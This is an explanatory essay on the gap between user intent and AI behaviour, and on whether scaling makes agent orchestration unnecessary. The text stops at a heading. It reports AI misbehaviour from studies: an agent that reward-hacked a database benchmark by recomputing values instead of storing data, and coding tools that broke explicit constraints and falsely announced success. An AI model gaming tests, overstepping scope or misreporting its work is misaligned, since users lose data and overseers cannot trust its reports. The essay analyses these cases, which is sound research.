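# The gap between what people ask of an AI system and what it does, and whether scaling closes it

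## What the gap is and where it opens

People tell AI systems what to do in ordinary language, and an ordinary request usually fits more than one behaviour. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, keeping one copy of each number gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while removing every number that occurs more than once gives 1, 3, 4. A large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and code from a written prompt, typically responds with a line of Python that keeps one copy of each number. The code runs and looks right, but a user who wanted both 2s removed has the wrong program, and nothing in the code shows that the request had another reading.

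Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. Intent here includes what the person has not said but would say if asked. A *specification* is any statement of what a system should do, and when several behaviours fit the same specification, the behaviour is *underdetermined*. Lahiri proposes that people and models turn requests into conditions that a computer can check. For the second reading, the condition is that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. This rules out 1, 2, 3, 4, but it does not fully determine the output. The answers 4, 3, 1 and 1, 1, 3, 4 both satisfy it, and presumably nobody wants 1, 1, 3, 4.

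### From request to outcome

A person puts a wish into words, and an AI system interprets the words and acts on them. The gap between the wish and the result can open before any of these steps, because the person may not yet have worked out everything they want. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a business that lets an AI system process refunds. Its managers may not realise that they want a person to approve large refunds until the first four-figure refund has gone through, so they could not have included this rule in their original instructions, however carefully they worded them.

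*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways the wording of a request can fail. It can omit something, as when a request to "put and get values" doesn't say whether the values should survive a crash. It can be ambiguous, as with "prioritize VIP traffic", which the networking team and the billing team will read differently. Its requirements can conflict, as when a strict speed target clashes with a rule to encrypt everything and nobody has ranked the two. And a requirement that was right last year may no longer match what people want. Omission is probably the hardest to guard against, because the missing part feels too obvious to write. The team asked an AI system to build a database within an "8 GB memory budget", and the first workable version filled all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing. The person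 who wrote the specification had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some headroom. Once the team added a line about headroom, the same system left roughly 15 percent free.

Records of real use exist for the later stages. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 logged sessions of developers working with AI coding tools. They found 16,118 breakdowns that were visible because the developer objected, some of which fell into more than one category. In 27 percent of the breakdowns, the tool had acted on a misreading of the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and got a page that scrolls endlessly. In 44 percent of these misreadings, the developer had left out something important.

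The most common failure, in 38 percent of the episodes, was that the tool broke a constraint the developer had stated outright. For example, one developer asked for a minimal change to one database column, and the tool turned it into a full migration. A clearer request would do little to help that developer, who had already been clear. The figure may somewhat overstate the problem because, as Tang and colleagues point out, developers are more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a small bug they can fix themselves. In 23 percent of episodes, the tool misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early, which falsely assured the user that it had done what they asked.

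### The database that stopped storing data

A program can also pass every test and still be useless. A key-value store is one of the simplest kinds of database. A user saves a value under a key and later uses the key to retrieve it. Liu and colleagues built Jitskit, a pipeline in which AI systems write custom key-value stores and revise them to run faster. After about twelve rounds without progress, one store ran about six times faster. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump, read the code and found a random-number generator where the code should have been looking up data.

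The trick worked because the benchmark used a fixed formula to generate each value from its key and a small seed. The new program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read. It returned the same bytes that had been written, so the correctness tests passed, and the whole workload now fitted in memory. The program would have lost a customer's actual data. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a *proxy* (a measurable stand-in for intent, such as a test suite) in a way its designers did not want.

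Krentsel and colleagues use the case to separate two gaps. In their notation a developer, human or AI, keeps revising a program $P$ until an evaluator $E$ accepts it:

$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}$$

$R$ stands for the written requirements and $M$ for the assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run. The formula leaves out the intent of the people concerned and the real world, which are what matter in the end. The *requirement gap* is the difference between intent and $R$. The *model gap* is the difference between the real world and $M$. The second name can be confusing in this field, and Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, explains that "model" there means a picture of the operating environment, not the AI model. Lorica's comparison with medical devices may be easier to follow. A manufacturer learns too little about a device meant for patients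 by testing it only on trained nurses.

According to Krentsel and colleagues, the requirement gap in the database case was that nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever values its clients supply. The model gap was that the test values were predictable, unlike real ones. More realistic test data would have narrowed the model gap, but $R$ would still have lacked the requirement.

That diagnosis is debatable. The sample specification that Liu and colleagues print requires a read to return the last value written, and a store that recomputes values from a formula would break that rule for any value the formula did not produce. If the store in question had the same rule, the problem lies mostly in the test data. The distinction between a requirement gap and a model gap is still useful, because fixing the first takes someone who knows what people want and fixing the second takes evidence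 about the world.

The third gap, which Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, is easier to close. It arises when a tester misses a case in which the program breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions. A mathematical proof can close it by covering every case that $M$ admits. But neither a proof nor more reviewers can close the two outer gaps if everyone works from the same incomplete $R$ and $M$. The same limit applies when AI systems check one another to improve reliability.

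### Agents, harnesses and orchestration

Suppose someone asks an AI system to arrange a trip to a conference in Lyon. A language model alone can only write a plausible itinerary. An *agent* is a model that uses tools in a loop. It searches for trains, reads the results, searches again, and fills in a booking form. The traveller is the agent's *principal*, the person it acts for, and the bookings the traveller has authorised are its *scope*. A *clarification* is a question the agent stops to ask, such as whether arriving after midnight is acceptable.

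The *harness* is all the software around the model that makes this possible, including the standing instructions, the browser, the memory of earlier steps, and the rule for when to stop. Usage has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is useful here because the dispute is about how much of the software around the model a better model could replace.

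The *orchestration layer* is the part of the harness that divides work, routes it, checks results or asks for approval. For the trip, it might route the train and hotel searches separately, compare the dates that come back, and hold the payment until the traveller agrees. In a *single-agent system*, one model does the whole job in one loop with one running record, so the late train is still on the record when the hotel search begins. A *multi-agent system* gives trains to one model instance and hotels to another, and the second receives the late arrival time only if a message includes it. Jitskit is a working multi-agent system with a planner, a coder, a critic, and an auditor that looks for reward hacking and adds tests against it. A single model can also have orchestration around it, such as a rule that the traveller must approve payments.

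### What scaling might and might not remove

*Scaling* means making models more capable through more computing power, data and training. Hardly anyone can run that experiment directly, so most studies compare a weaker model with a stronger one, often last year's with this year's. But the newer model has usually also had different alignment training, which shapes how it treats instructions, when it asks or refuses, and how candidly it reports. If it oversteps less often, the cause may be its greater capability, or its developer may have specifically trained it not to overstep. Likewise, if it oversteps more often, that doesn't prove that greater capability makes models less obedient.

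This problem is worse in field data. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of those that remained. Over the same months the models changed, and more of the sessions came from command-line tools, to which developers tend to delegate larger jobs. The researchers addressed the shift in tools by analysing command-line and editor sessions separately, and the shares still grew. They say they cannot isolate the effect of the model changes.

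The argument that scaling removes the need for orchestration starts from an experience many engineers have had. They add a planner because the model loses track of long jobs, or a checker because it makes mistakes, and then a stronger model makes the extra software unnecessary. Davis (2026) writes in *The Humanoid Lesson* that whenever engineers build a system to make up for a weakness in language models, "the next generation of models doesn't need it". If this pattern continued far enough, one capable model would plan, route and check its own work, with very little software around it. Davis accepts that unwritten knowledge inside organisations would still be a problem, because it is about as hard for AI systems to get at as it is for people.

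The opposing claim starts from that remainder. Krentsel and colleagues expect more capable agents to change which gaps are left without eliminating them. A storage agent might master ordinary deletion and still have no way to tell whether a deleted file should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. More examples of ordinary deletion won't settle that, because someone with the authority has to decide it. The opposing claim also concerns control. A model can understand an instruction and still not follow it, so skill at a task does not guarantee that the agent stays within the task's scope. Krentsel and colleagues present the first part of the claim, that some gaps will remain, as an expectation, and they call for research that measures how often unresolved gaps occur and how much harm they cause as capability rises.

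The two claims conflict over only part of the orchestration layer. Splitting a job into steps makes up for missing skill, which scaling supplies. An approval step lets the principal make a decision that is theirs however skilled the model is. Checking falls between these cases, because a check may catch mistakes that a better model would not make, or a misunderstanding that the model cannot detect.

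### Late-2026 agents and the kinds of evidence

AI models' skill is no longer in much doubt. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large suite of tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task the leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart. The November 2026 update adds far longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models do better at coding, where a computer can check the answer, than at tasks that call for judgment. METR also had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the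 evaluations useful.

Automatic checking matters for the intent gap because a computer can only check an answer once somebody has worked out what counts as success. Gains on automatically checked tasks therefore show what a model can do after a person has closed most of the requirement gap by hand, and everyday work is rarely that well specified. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight, since they are one commentator's arithmetic and depend on an extrapolation, but only a large error would erase a difference of that size.

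Theory can show where the gaps could be closed at all. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If its owner cares only that the sum is right, a specification can state that exactly and a test can check all 65,536 pairs of inputs, which leaves no gap. But they argue that nobody can certify the gaps closed for software in a changing world. Those gaps might still be tiny in practice, and this type of argument doesn't establish their size.

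Experiments can show what causes a failure because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) had 14 models write programs that look up internet addresses, using a specification that left out one security check. All 42 programs were open to the attack that the check prevents, although 13 of the 14 models could describe the check when asked. After a paragraph asking for the check was added to the specification, the attack worked on 13 of 38 programs. The rate of a second weakness, which the specification already covered, stayed at 24 percent. This suggests that most of the failure came from the omission and little of it from models not knowing about the check. Because the experimenters chose what to omit, the experiment doesn't measure how often real developers leave out such a requirement.

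That requires logs of ordinary work, like those Tang and colleagues used, with real requests from people who had not thought everything through. Such logs are also incomplete. If a developer repairs the code without mentioning it, the repair doesn't appear in them, and in 27 percent of the episodes the conversation showed that something had gone wrong but not why.

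## Theory: why an instruction in ordinary language leaves behaviour open

An instruction can leave behaviour open because a word in it has two meanings, because a word has no precise boundary, because the speaker took something for granted, or because the speaker hasn't decided yet. Careful wording fixes only some of these problems, and philosophers and lawyers had mostly worked out which ones long before language models existed.

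### Where the openness comes from

Ambiguity is the easiest of these to fix. An ambiguous phrase, such as "remove duplicates", has a few distinct readings, and the speaker can identify the right one with one more sentence. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who won the race?", which nobody can answer without knowing which race is meant.

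A vague instruction has no list of readings to choose from. "Meet me at 3 o'clock" allows 3:01 and rules out 4:00, but no particular minute separates the two. Adding "exactly" narrows the range, as Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend note in *Position* (2026), but still leaves more than one acceptable time. Narrowing the range still helps. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a puzzle task in which models placed pieces by following a partner's instructions, and their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers made the instructions vaguer.

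A sentence can be free of both faults and still not settle what to do. Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, argued that even a literal sentence applies to the world only against a background of unstated assumptions. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, sets out some of Searle's examples. A diner who orders a steak with fried potatoes assumes that the restaurant will not deliver it to the diner's house or encase it in concrete. A gardener told to "cut the grass" who stabs the lawn with a knife has disobeyed, and so has a guest told to "cut the cake" who uses a lawnmower, although "cut" is not ambiguous.

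Adding words doesn't remove the problem, because the assumptions behind any order are indefinite in number and each one the diner spells out brings in others. "On a plate, on this table" still relies on the waiter to put the plate the right way up. Searle had earlier held that people can say whatever they can mean, and Recanati finds it hard to reconcile the two positions. The philosopher Jerrold Katz defended the earlier position, arguing that a fully explicit sentence always exists and that people use shorter ones to save effort. If Katz is right, a patient enough writer could make an instruction fully explicit, which Searle's later view rules out. The disagreement makes little difference to someone typing a quick request.

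Language models probably handle this kind of background best, because so much of it is in their training text. They are more likely to miss the parts that few people write down, like the spare memory requirement that was mistakenly left out of the database specification.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the more radical doubt that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because a reader can interpret any rule so that any action accords with it (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) explains Saul Kripke's version, which uses arithmetic. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now works out 68 + 57, which is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives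 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has ever done fits both meanings. Appealing to a rule in the person's head doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too, and Kripke argues that preferring the simpler hypothesis doesn't help either.

In practice, the sceptic's argument means that no finite set of examples singles out one program. The database that passed its tests without storing anything resembled quus, in that it gave the intended results on the cases tested but not on others. The argument is no reason to think that instructions are meaningless. Kripke called the sceptic's conclusion, that nobody means anything, "insane and intolerable" and looked for a way out of it.

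Lawyers often meet a milder version of this problem. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or aeroplanes. Hart calls this uncertainty *open texture*. Rules of interpretation can reduce the number of unclear cases but cannot eliminate them, because these rules also consist of general words that need interpretation. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to an earlier lecture of Hart's, Fuller asked about a working army truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. As Schauer explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart thought that rules have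 a core of clear applications, while Fuller insisted that the language of a rule never determines an outcome by itself.

Both problems arise for an agent with a rule such as "don't delete user data". The rule clearly protects a customer's photographs. Hart's problem arises with a folder of thumbnails that the software can regenerate, because it is unclear whether they count as user data. Fuller's arises when a customer asks for all their own data to be erased, because the rule's wording forbids this even though its purpose does not.

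Hart also explains why nobody should even hope for a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The people who banned vehicles chose quiet over cars. When a child turns up with an electric toy car, they have to choose between quiet and the child's fun, and until they do, there is no answer for a reader to find. The managers who had not thought about large refunds had likewise not decided what they wanted. Wagner and colleagues call such wishes *latent preferences*, which people discover through trial and error.

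Leaving some choices open does no harm. Someone who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" may not mind which one they get. A manager who says "handle the deployment" is delegating, and will accept most of what a sensible engineer decides. An agent that treated every open choice as a possible misunderstanding would be exhausting to work with.

### Dijkstra's case against programming in English

People designed programming languages partly to escape this openness. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1978) argued against the hope that computers would become easier to use if people could instruct them in Dutch or English. He thought formal symbols make programming easier, not harder, because a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude most nonsense automatically. In their native language, people easily make statements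 "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also argued that Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that symbolic algebra later let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. He suspected that machines programmable in English would be as hard to build as to use.

The first half of the hunch, that such machines would be hard to build, held up for decades. *FASTRIC* (2025), which proposes a specification language for prompts, describes a 1990s system that accepted only a restricted form of English and never scaled. Developers then built such machines by training large language models to follow instructions. The second half, that the machines would be hard to use, has held up better. A mistake in a formal language often produces an error message, whereas an English request with two readings produces a working program for one of them and no error message.

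Dijkstra had less to say about jobs where looseness saves work. Wagner and colleagues try to locate the point at which it stops doing so. They define a task's *specificity*, $\sigma$, as the amount of information, in bits, that the output must carry about what the user had in mind. "Generate a poem" has low specificity and reproducing a particular image has the maximum. The length of a natural-language description, $L_{\text{NL}}$, then has a lower limit:

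$$L_{\text{NL}} \geq \sigma + \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the overhead of describing a special subject in a general-purpose language. A formal description fixes every detail whether or not the task needs it, so its length is $H + R$, where $H$ is the information in a complete output and $R$ is the formal language's own redundancy. English is therefore certain to be longer once $\sigma$ exceeds $H + R - \Delta$. With invented values of 1,000 bits for $H$, 100 for $R$ and 300 for $\Delta$, the crossover is at 800 bits. If $R$ exceeds $\Delta$, there is no crossover.

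The theorem is about length, but length is only part of what matters to a user. Someone who can't program will prefer a very long English description to a short formal one. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, argues that demanding formal specifications moves the burden of precision onto whoever writes them, and that for a messy application the specification can be harder to write than the program. Formal text can also have gaps. The essay's sample test unintentionally has one, because it checks only that a sorting function returns numbers in ascending order, and a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

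### The best any reader can do

Suppose a hundred people type "Who won the race?" on the same Sunday evening. Seventy mean the grand prix and thirty mean the marathon, but nothing in their messages or circumstances shows who means which. A reader who knows both results and gives one answer can satisfy at most seventy of them, however intelligent that reader is.

The general statement needs two symbols. Let $Z$ be the intent and let $E$ be all the evidence the reader has, including the words, the context and general knowledge. For any particular evidence, the best policy is to pick the most probable intent, and the chance of being right is that intent's probability. Averaging over all the evidence that might turn up gives the limit:

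$$P(\text{match}) \leq \mathbb{E}\left[\max_z P(Z = z \mid E)\right]$$

A more skilled reader gets closer to this limit. A poor reader who answers "the marathon" satisfies thirty people, while a better one satisfies seventy. The reader needs more evidence to satisfy more than seventy. If twenty of the thirty marathon people had mentioned their running club earlier in the conversation, a reader who noticed could satisfy ninety. Extra evidence never lowers the limit on average, and it raises the limit only if it would sometimes change the reader's best guess. A clue that raises the marathon's probability from 30 to 45 percent doesn't change the answer, so the number of people satisfied stays the same.

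The bound applies when the reader has to commit to one reading. Here the reader could give both results, and a coding agent can sometimes add a setting that serves two readings. Neither approach works when the task is to delete a file or send an email.

Skill and evidence are not fully separate either. General knowledge counts as evidence, and a model trained on more text has more of it, so part of what people call scaling raises the limit. Training can teach a model that most people who ask about "the race" on that Sunday mean the grand prix, but not what a particular stranger means.

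Vashurin and colleagues split the expected error of a prediction along these lines. In the version that measures error in bits, the split is:

$$\text{risk} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z[H(p_Z)]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z[D(p_Z \,\|\, p)]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{D(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{model error}}$$

Here $p_Z$ is the true distribution of answers once the intent is known, $p$ is the true distribution given only the request, and $q$ is the model's prediction. $H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and $D$ measures how far one distribution is from another. If a model wrongly thinks the two races are equally likely, its total risk is 1 bit. Correcting its estimate to 70 and 30 percent removes 0.12 bits, and the other 0.88 bits disappear only when the person asking says which race they meant. The chance term is zero because both races are over.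 If the question were who will win next week, that term would be positive, and neither a better model nor a clearer question could remove it.

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating a prompt as a channel with limited capacity. If there are more possible tasks than the channel can distinguish, different tasks produce the same prompt, and more data and larger models cannot reduce the resulting error below a certain level. The paper's example is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. If true severity runs continuously from 0 to 1, everyone in a band of width 0.1 gives the same number, and the best a doctor or a model can do is assume the middle of the band.

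Some error is unavoidable in this example, but it is typically only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would rarely change a treatment. A proof that some error must remain does not establish whether that error is large enough to matter. The patient can also describe the pain in words or send a photograph, and Mguni and colleagues accept that richer inputs may lower the minimum error.

### Looking for more evidence

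That concession leads to the best reply to arguments of this kind: they assume the evidence is fixed, but an agent can gather more. A coding agent can read the project's files, its change history and the team's old discussions, and a travel agent can look at past bookings. Both can also ask the user questions. A more capable agent will find more of the available evidence and ask better questions, so skill raises the limit indirectly, by giving the agent more evidence.

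*LHAW* (2026) removed details from tasks and found that, on one benchmark, letting the model Opus 4.5 question the user raised its success rate from 47 to 78 percent. With the full instructions, the rate was 100 percent. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to ask questions, decide when to stop asking, and write out what they infer the user wants.

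An agent can work out what someone intended only if evidence of it exists somewhere. *The Intent Debt* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of a 300-millisecond delay in a program's response to typing. The delay could be a deliberate design decision, the result of a benchmark, or a number that someone typed once and never looked at again. If nobody recorded the reason, an agent can read every file and still only guess, and Osmani worries that it will offer a confident explanation anyway. Asking the programmer works if the programmer remembers. If the person hasn't yet formed an intent, asking won't reveal one, although showing them a draft may prompt them to decide.

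Questions also take the principal's time, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. Suppose a wrong guess causes 60 minutes of rework, while a question takes 2 minutes and always gets a correct answer. An agent whose best guess is right with probability $p$ loses $60(1-p)$ minutes on average by guessing, so it should ask when $p$ is below about 96.7 percent and guess when it is above. Guessing loses an average of 6 minutes at 90 percent and 0.6 minutes at 99 percent.

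Small doubts add up over a long job. If a job contains 50 independent choices and the agent is 90 percent sure of each, the chance that every one matches the intent is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. At 99 percent each, it is about 60 percent. So an agent that guesses only when it is 99 percent sure, as the rule recommends, will still get something wrong in about two jobs out of five. Guessing is still the better policy, because fifty guesses lead to an expected 30 minutes of rework, while fifty questions would take 100 minutes, but the person who receives the work may disagree.

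These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If a wrong guess would destroy a week's work, say 2,400 minutes, an agent should ask even at 99 percent confidence, because guessing loses 24 minutes on average. If one answer in twenty still leaves the agent with the wrong idea, asking takes an average of 5 minutes instead of 2, only slightly less than guessing at 90 percent confidence. Choices within a job are also seldom independent. If all fifty depend on a single interpretation of the request, and the agent is 90 percent confident in it, the chance that they all match what the principal wants is 90 percent. For real jobs, the chance falls somewhere between 0.5 and 90 percent, and the principal won't care about some of the fifty choices.

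The rule also needs an accurate value for $p$. An agent that is 99 percent confident but right only 90 percent of the time will guess when it should ask. Vashurin and colleagues tested whether estimates of their specification term could identify the ambiguous questions in a set of 1,971. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, the estimate ranked the ambiguous one higher 60 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the models used, compared with 50 percent by chance. Total uncertainty did so only about 52 percent of the time. Separating the terms helps, but ranking the pair correctly 67 percent of the time is still a weak basis for deciding when to interrupt someone.

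### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

An agent could avoid interrupting its principal by inferring what the principal wants from what the principal does. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine what someone wants, even for an observer who can predict every action perfectly.

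They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function* $R$ scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A *planner* $p$, which contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness, turns $R$ into a *policy* $\pi$, an account of what the person does in every situation. The observer knows $\pi$ and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ that satisfies $p(R) = \pi$.

Far too many pairs of a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions, and a set of wants $R$ fit the same behaviour for the behaviour alone to show which pair is right. Someone who eats a biscuit every afternoon may want the biscuit and be good at getting what they want. They may want to lose weight but have little willpower. Or they may hate biscuits and always choose what they like least. This last kind of explanation is available for everybody. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, where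 $-p$ is the planner that does with any set of wants what $p$ would do with the opposite set, so $-p$ acts on $-R$ exactly as $p$ acts on $R$.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Two minus signs add almost nothing to that length, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, whatever the person does is exactly what they most wanted to do, so they have never made a mistake. Both require little more than a description of $\pi$, while a sensible account also has to record how strong each bias is and when it operates.

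Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the minimum complexity, and that the reversed one is about as simple as the original, for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence for this is qualitative, such as the finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

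Machines may still be able to work out what people want despite this result. People do it constantly, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, that observation alone cannot supply. A language model has presumably absorbed many of these assumptions from millions of passages in which people explain one another's motives. The result rules out inferring what people want through better prediction alone. This matters most in cases that the shared assumptions don't settle. For example, a log in which a manager approves every refund within four seconds is consistent with a manager who wants refunds to go out fast or one who has stopped reading them.

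### Incomplete contracts

Employers face a related problem with the people they hire, and economists have studied it for decades. A complete contract would set out what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare such a contract with a perfect reward function for an AI system, and argue that both are unattainable for much the same reasons. The parties can't think of everything, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to verify the facts on which a clause depends, just as an engineer may be unable to build a reward that depends on them. Even a simple agreement such as "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" presumably lapses if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard badly specified rewards as "routine, predictable,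 and largely unavoidable".

Economists also give a reason for leaving contracts incomplete on purpose. Two parties who expect to know more next month may do better to sign a short contract now and renegotiate later. The same applies to instructions when the principal has not yet formed an intent, since a long instruction would only record guesses about what they will want. Someone must then have the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves out. In the economic models, joint value is highest when that authority goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most.

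Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. After it learns a route, somebody puts a vase of water in the way. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks round it. The worker's contract has *implied terms*, which come from custom and law rather than the document, including one that the worker shouldn't break things.

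Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about systems that learn from a numerical reward. A current language model controlling the robot would almost certainly steer round the vase, because it has learned from its training text that the instruction implies not breaking things. Their harder cases remain difficult. The boxes may contain medical equipment that trauma patients need at once, in which case the vase hardly matters. Or the vase may be sacred to those same patients, who believe that breaking it will make recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all such norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, and that an AI system will have to consult norms outside itself, as the worker does.

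### How people manage

Incomplete instructions can be good enough. People work from them every day, and most of the time it goes well. A plumber, for example, can do a job that the customer has only partly described. But the plumber relies on more than intelligence, so a model that is just as capable will not necessarily do as well.

Shared norms settle part of what an instruction leaves open. Hart observed that general words work at all only because people agree in their judgments about familiar cases. The plumber and the householder agree about a great deal before either speaks. A model can learn widely shared norms from text, but it has more difficulty with local ones. Osmani points out that new colleagues used to absorb a team's unwritten reasons over years of conversation and code review, while an agent starts most sessions without any of them. A memory of earlier sessions helps only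 to the extent that someone mentioned the reasons in them.

People also rely on correction. The law of negligence requires drivers to take reasonable care and, as Hart describes, leaves the courts to decide after an accident what that care required. An employer similarly checks on a new worker. Correction works well when people notice mistakes early and can undo them. An agent that makes fifty choices in ten minutes may finish the job before anyone has checked the first choice, and later choices may build on it.

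The worker who breaks the vase may also have to pay for it, lose the job, acquire a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say all of these help make an incomplete contract safe to sign. An AI agent has no wages to lose. The company that deploys it can pay damages and so has a reason to be careful, but it isn't there when the agent reaches the vase. How much the company's caution affects the agent's behaviour depends on how the developer trained the agent and what the company allows it to do.

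## Theory: the argument that one capable model needs no orchestration

Engineers who have seen a stronger model make their planner or checker unnecessary may expect the same of the whole orchestration layer. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Orchestration exists because models fail at something.
2. Scaling removes those failures.
3. In the long run, general methods that use more computing power beat structure that people design by hand.
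4. Every handoff from one agent to another loses information.

The conclusion is that a capable enough model works better without orchestration. If scaling removes the failures that orchestration compensates for, orchestration becomes unnecessary, and if handoffs also lose information, it becomes harmful. The claim about general methods is a historical reason to expect scaling to remove those failures.

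### Who expects the harness to disappear

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, holds a strong version of this view. Engineers used to build systems that called an ordinary model many times to get something like reasoning out of it. In remarks reprinted in Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026), Brown says that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, made those systems unnecessary and that the extra structure often makes results worse. He expects the scaffolds now built on reasoning models to become unnecessary too. He expects the same of routers, which choose a model for each request, because OpenAI wants a single model that handles everything.

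Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, predicts that almost all harness code will "dissolve into the next generation of models" and advises teams to expect to replace theirs within about 90 days. But Lee expects sub-agents to survive where work can run in parallel or where separate jobs need separate records, and wants any agent that touches real customer data to have a short list of permitted tools. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, thinks models will absorb memory, the choice of tools and the coordination of other agents, leaving the harness to handle permissions, identity, trust and legibility. Boris Cherny of Anthropic describes the coding agent Claude Code as "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model".

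Even those who argue that a capable model needs no orchestration would keep some of it, though not all would keep the same parts. Others disagree. Jerry Liu, who runs LlamaIndex, a company that makes software for building agents, maintains that the biggest barrier to getting value from AI is the user's ability to design the context and workflow around the model. Latent Space notes that people on each side sell the kind of product they praise.

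### Sutton's lesson and what it covers

The historical premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton found that over seventy years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which improved for a while before a more general method with far more computing power overtook it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision went through much the same change.

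Lee finds the pattern in agent software too. In 2024 the engineer Lance Martin built a research assistant in which one model call split a report into sections and parallel workers wrote them. The fixed workflow helped because models could not yet use tools reliably. Once they could, Martin rebuilt the system around several agents but kept the parallel writing, even though the weakness it was meant to work around was gone. The sections no longer fitted together, and the reports improved when Martin moved all the writing into one final step.

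Sutton's complaint, though, is about building in "how we think we think". A pipeline with a planner, a writer and a critic does this, because it copies the way a human office might divide the work, but other kinds of orchestration don't. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power, and search means trying many possibilities and comparing them. A harness that has a hundred copies of a model attempt a problem and keeps the best answer is using search, as the 1997 chess program did.

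All of Sutton's examples also had a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly. More computing power won because it produced better scores. A rule that a manager must approve large refunds doesn't specify how to process refunds, so a better method of processing them isn't an alternative to it.

### What a handoff can lose

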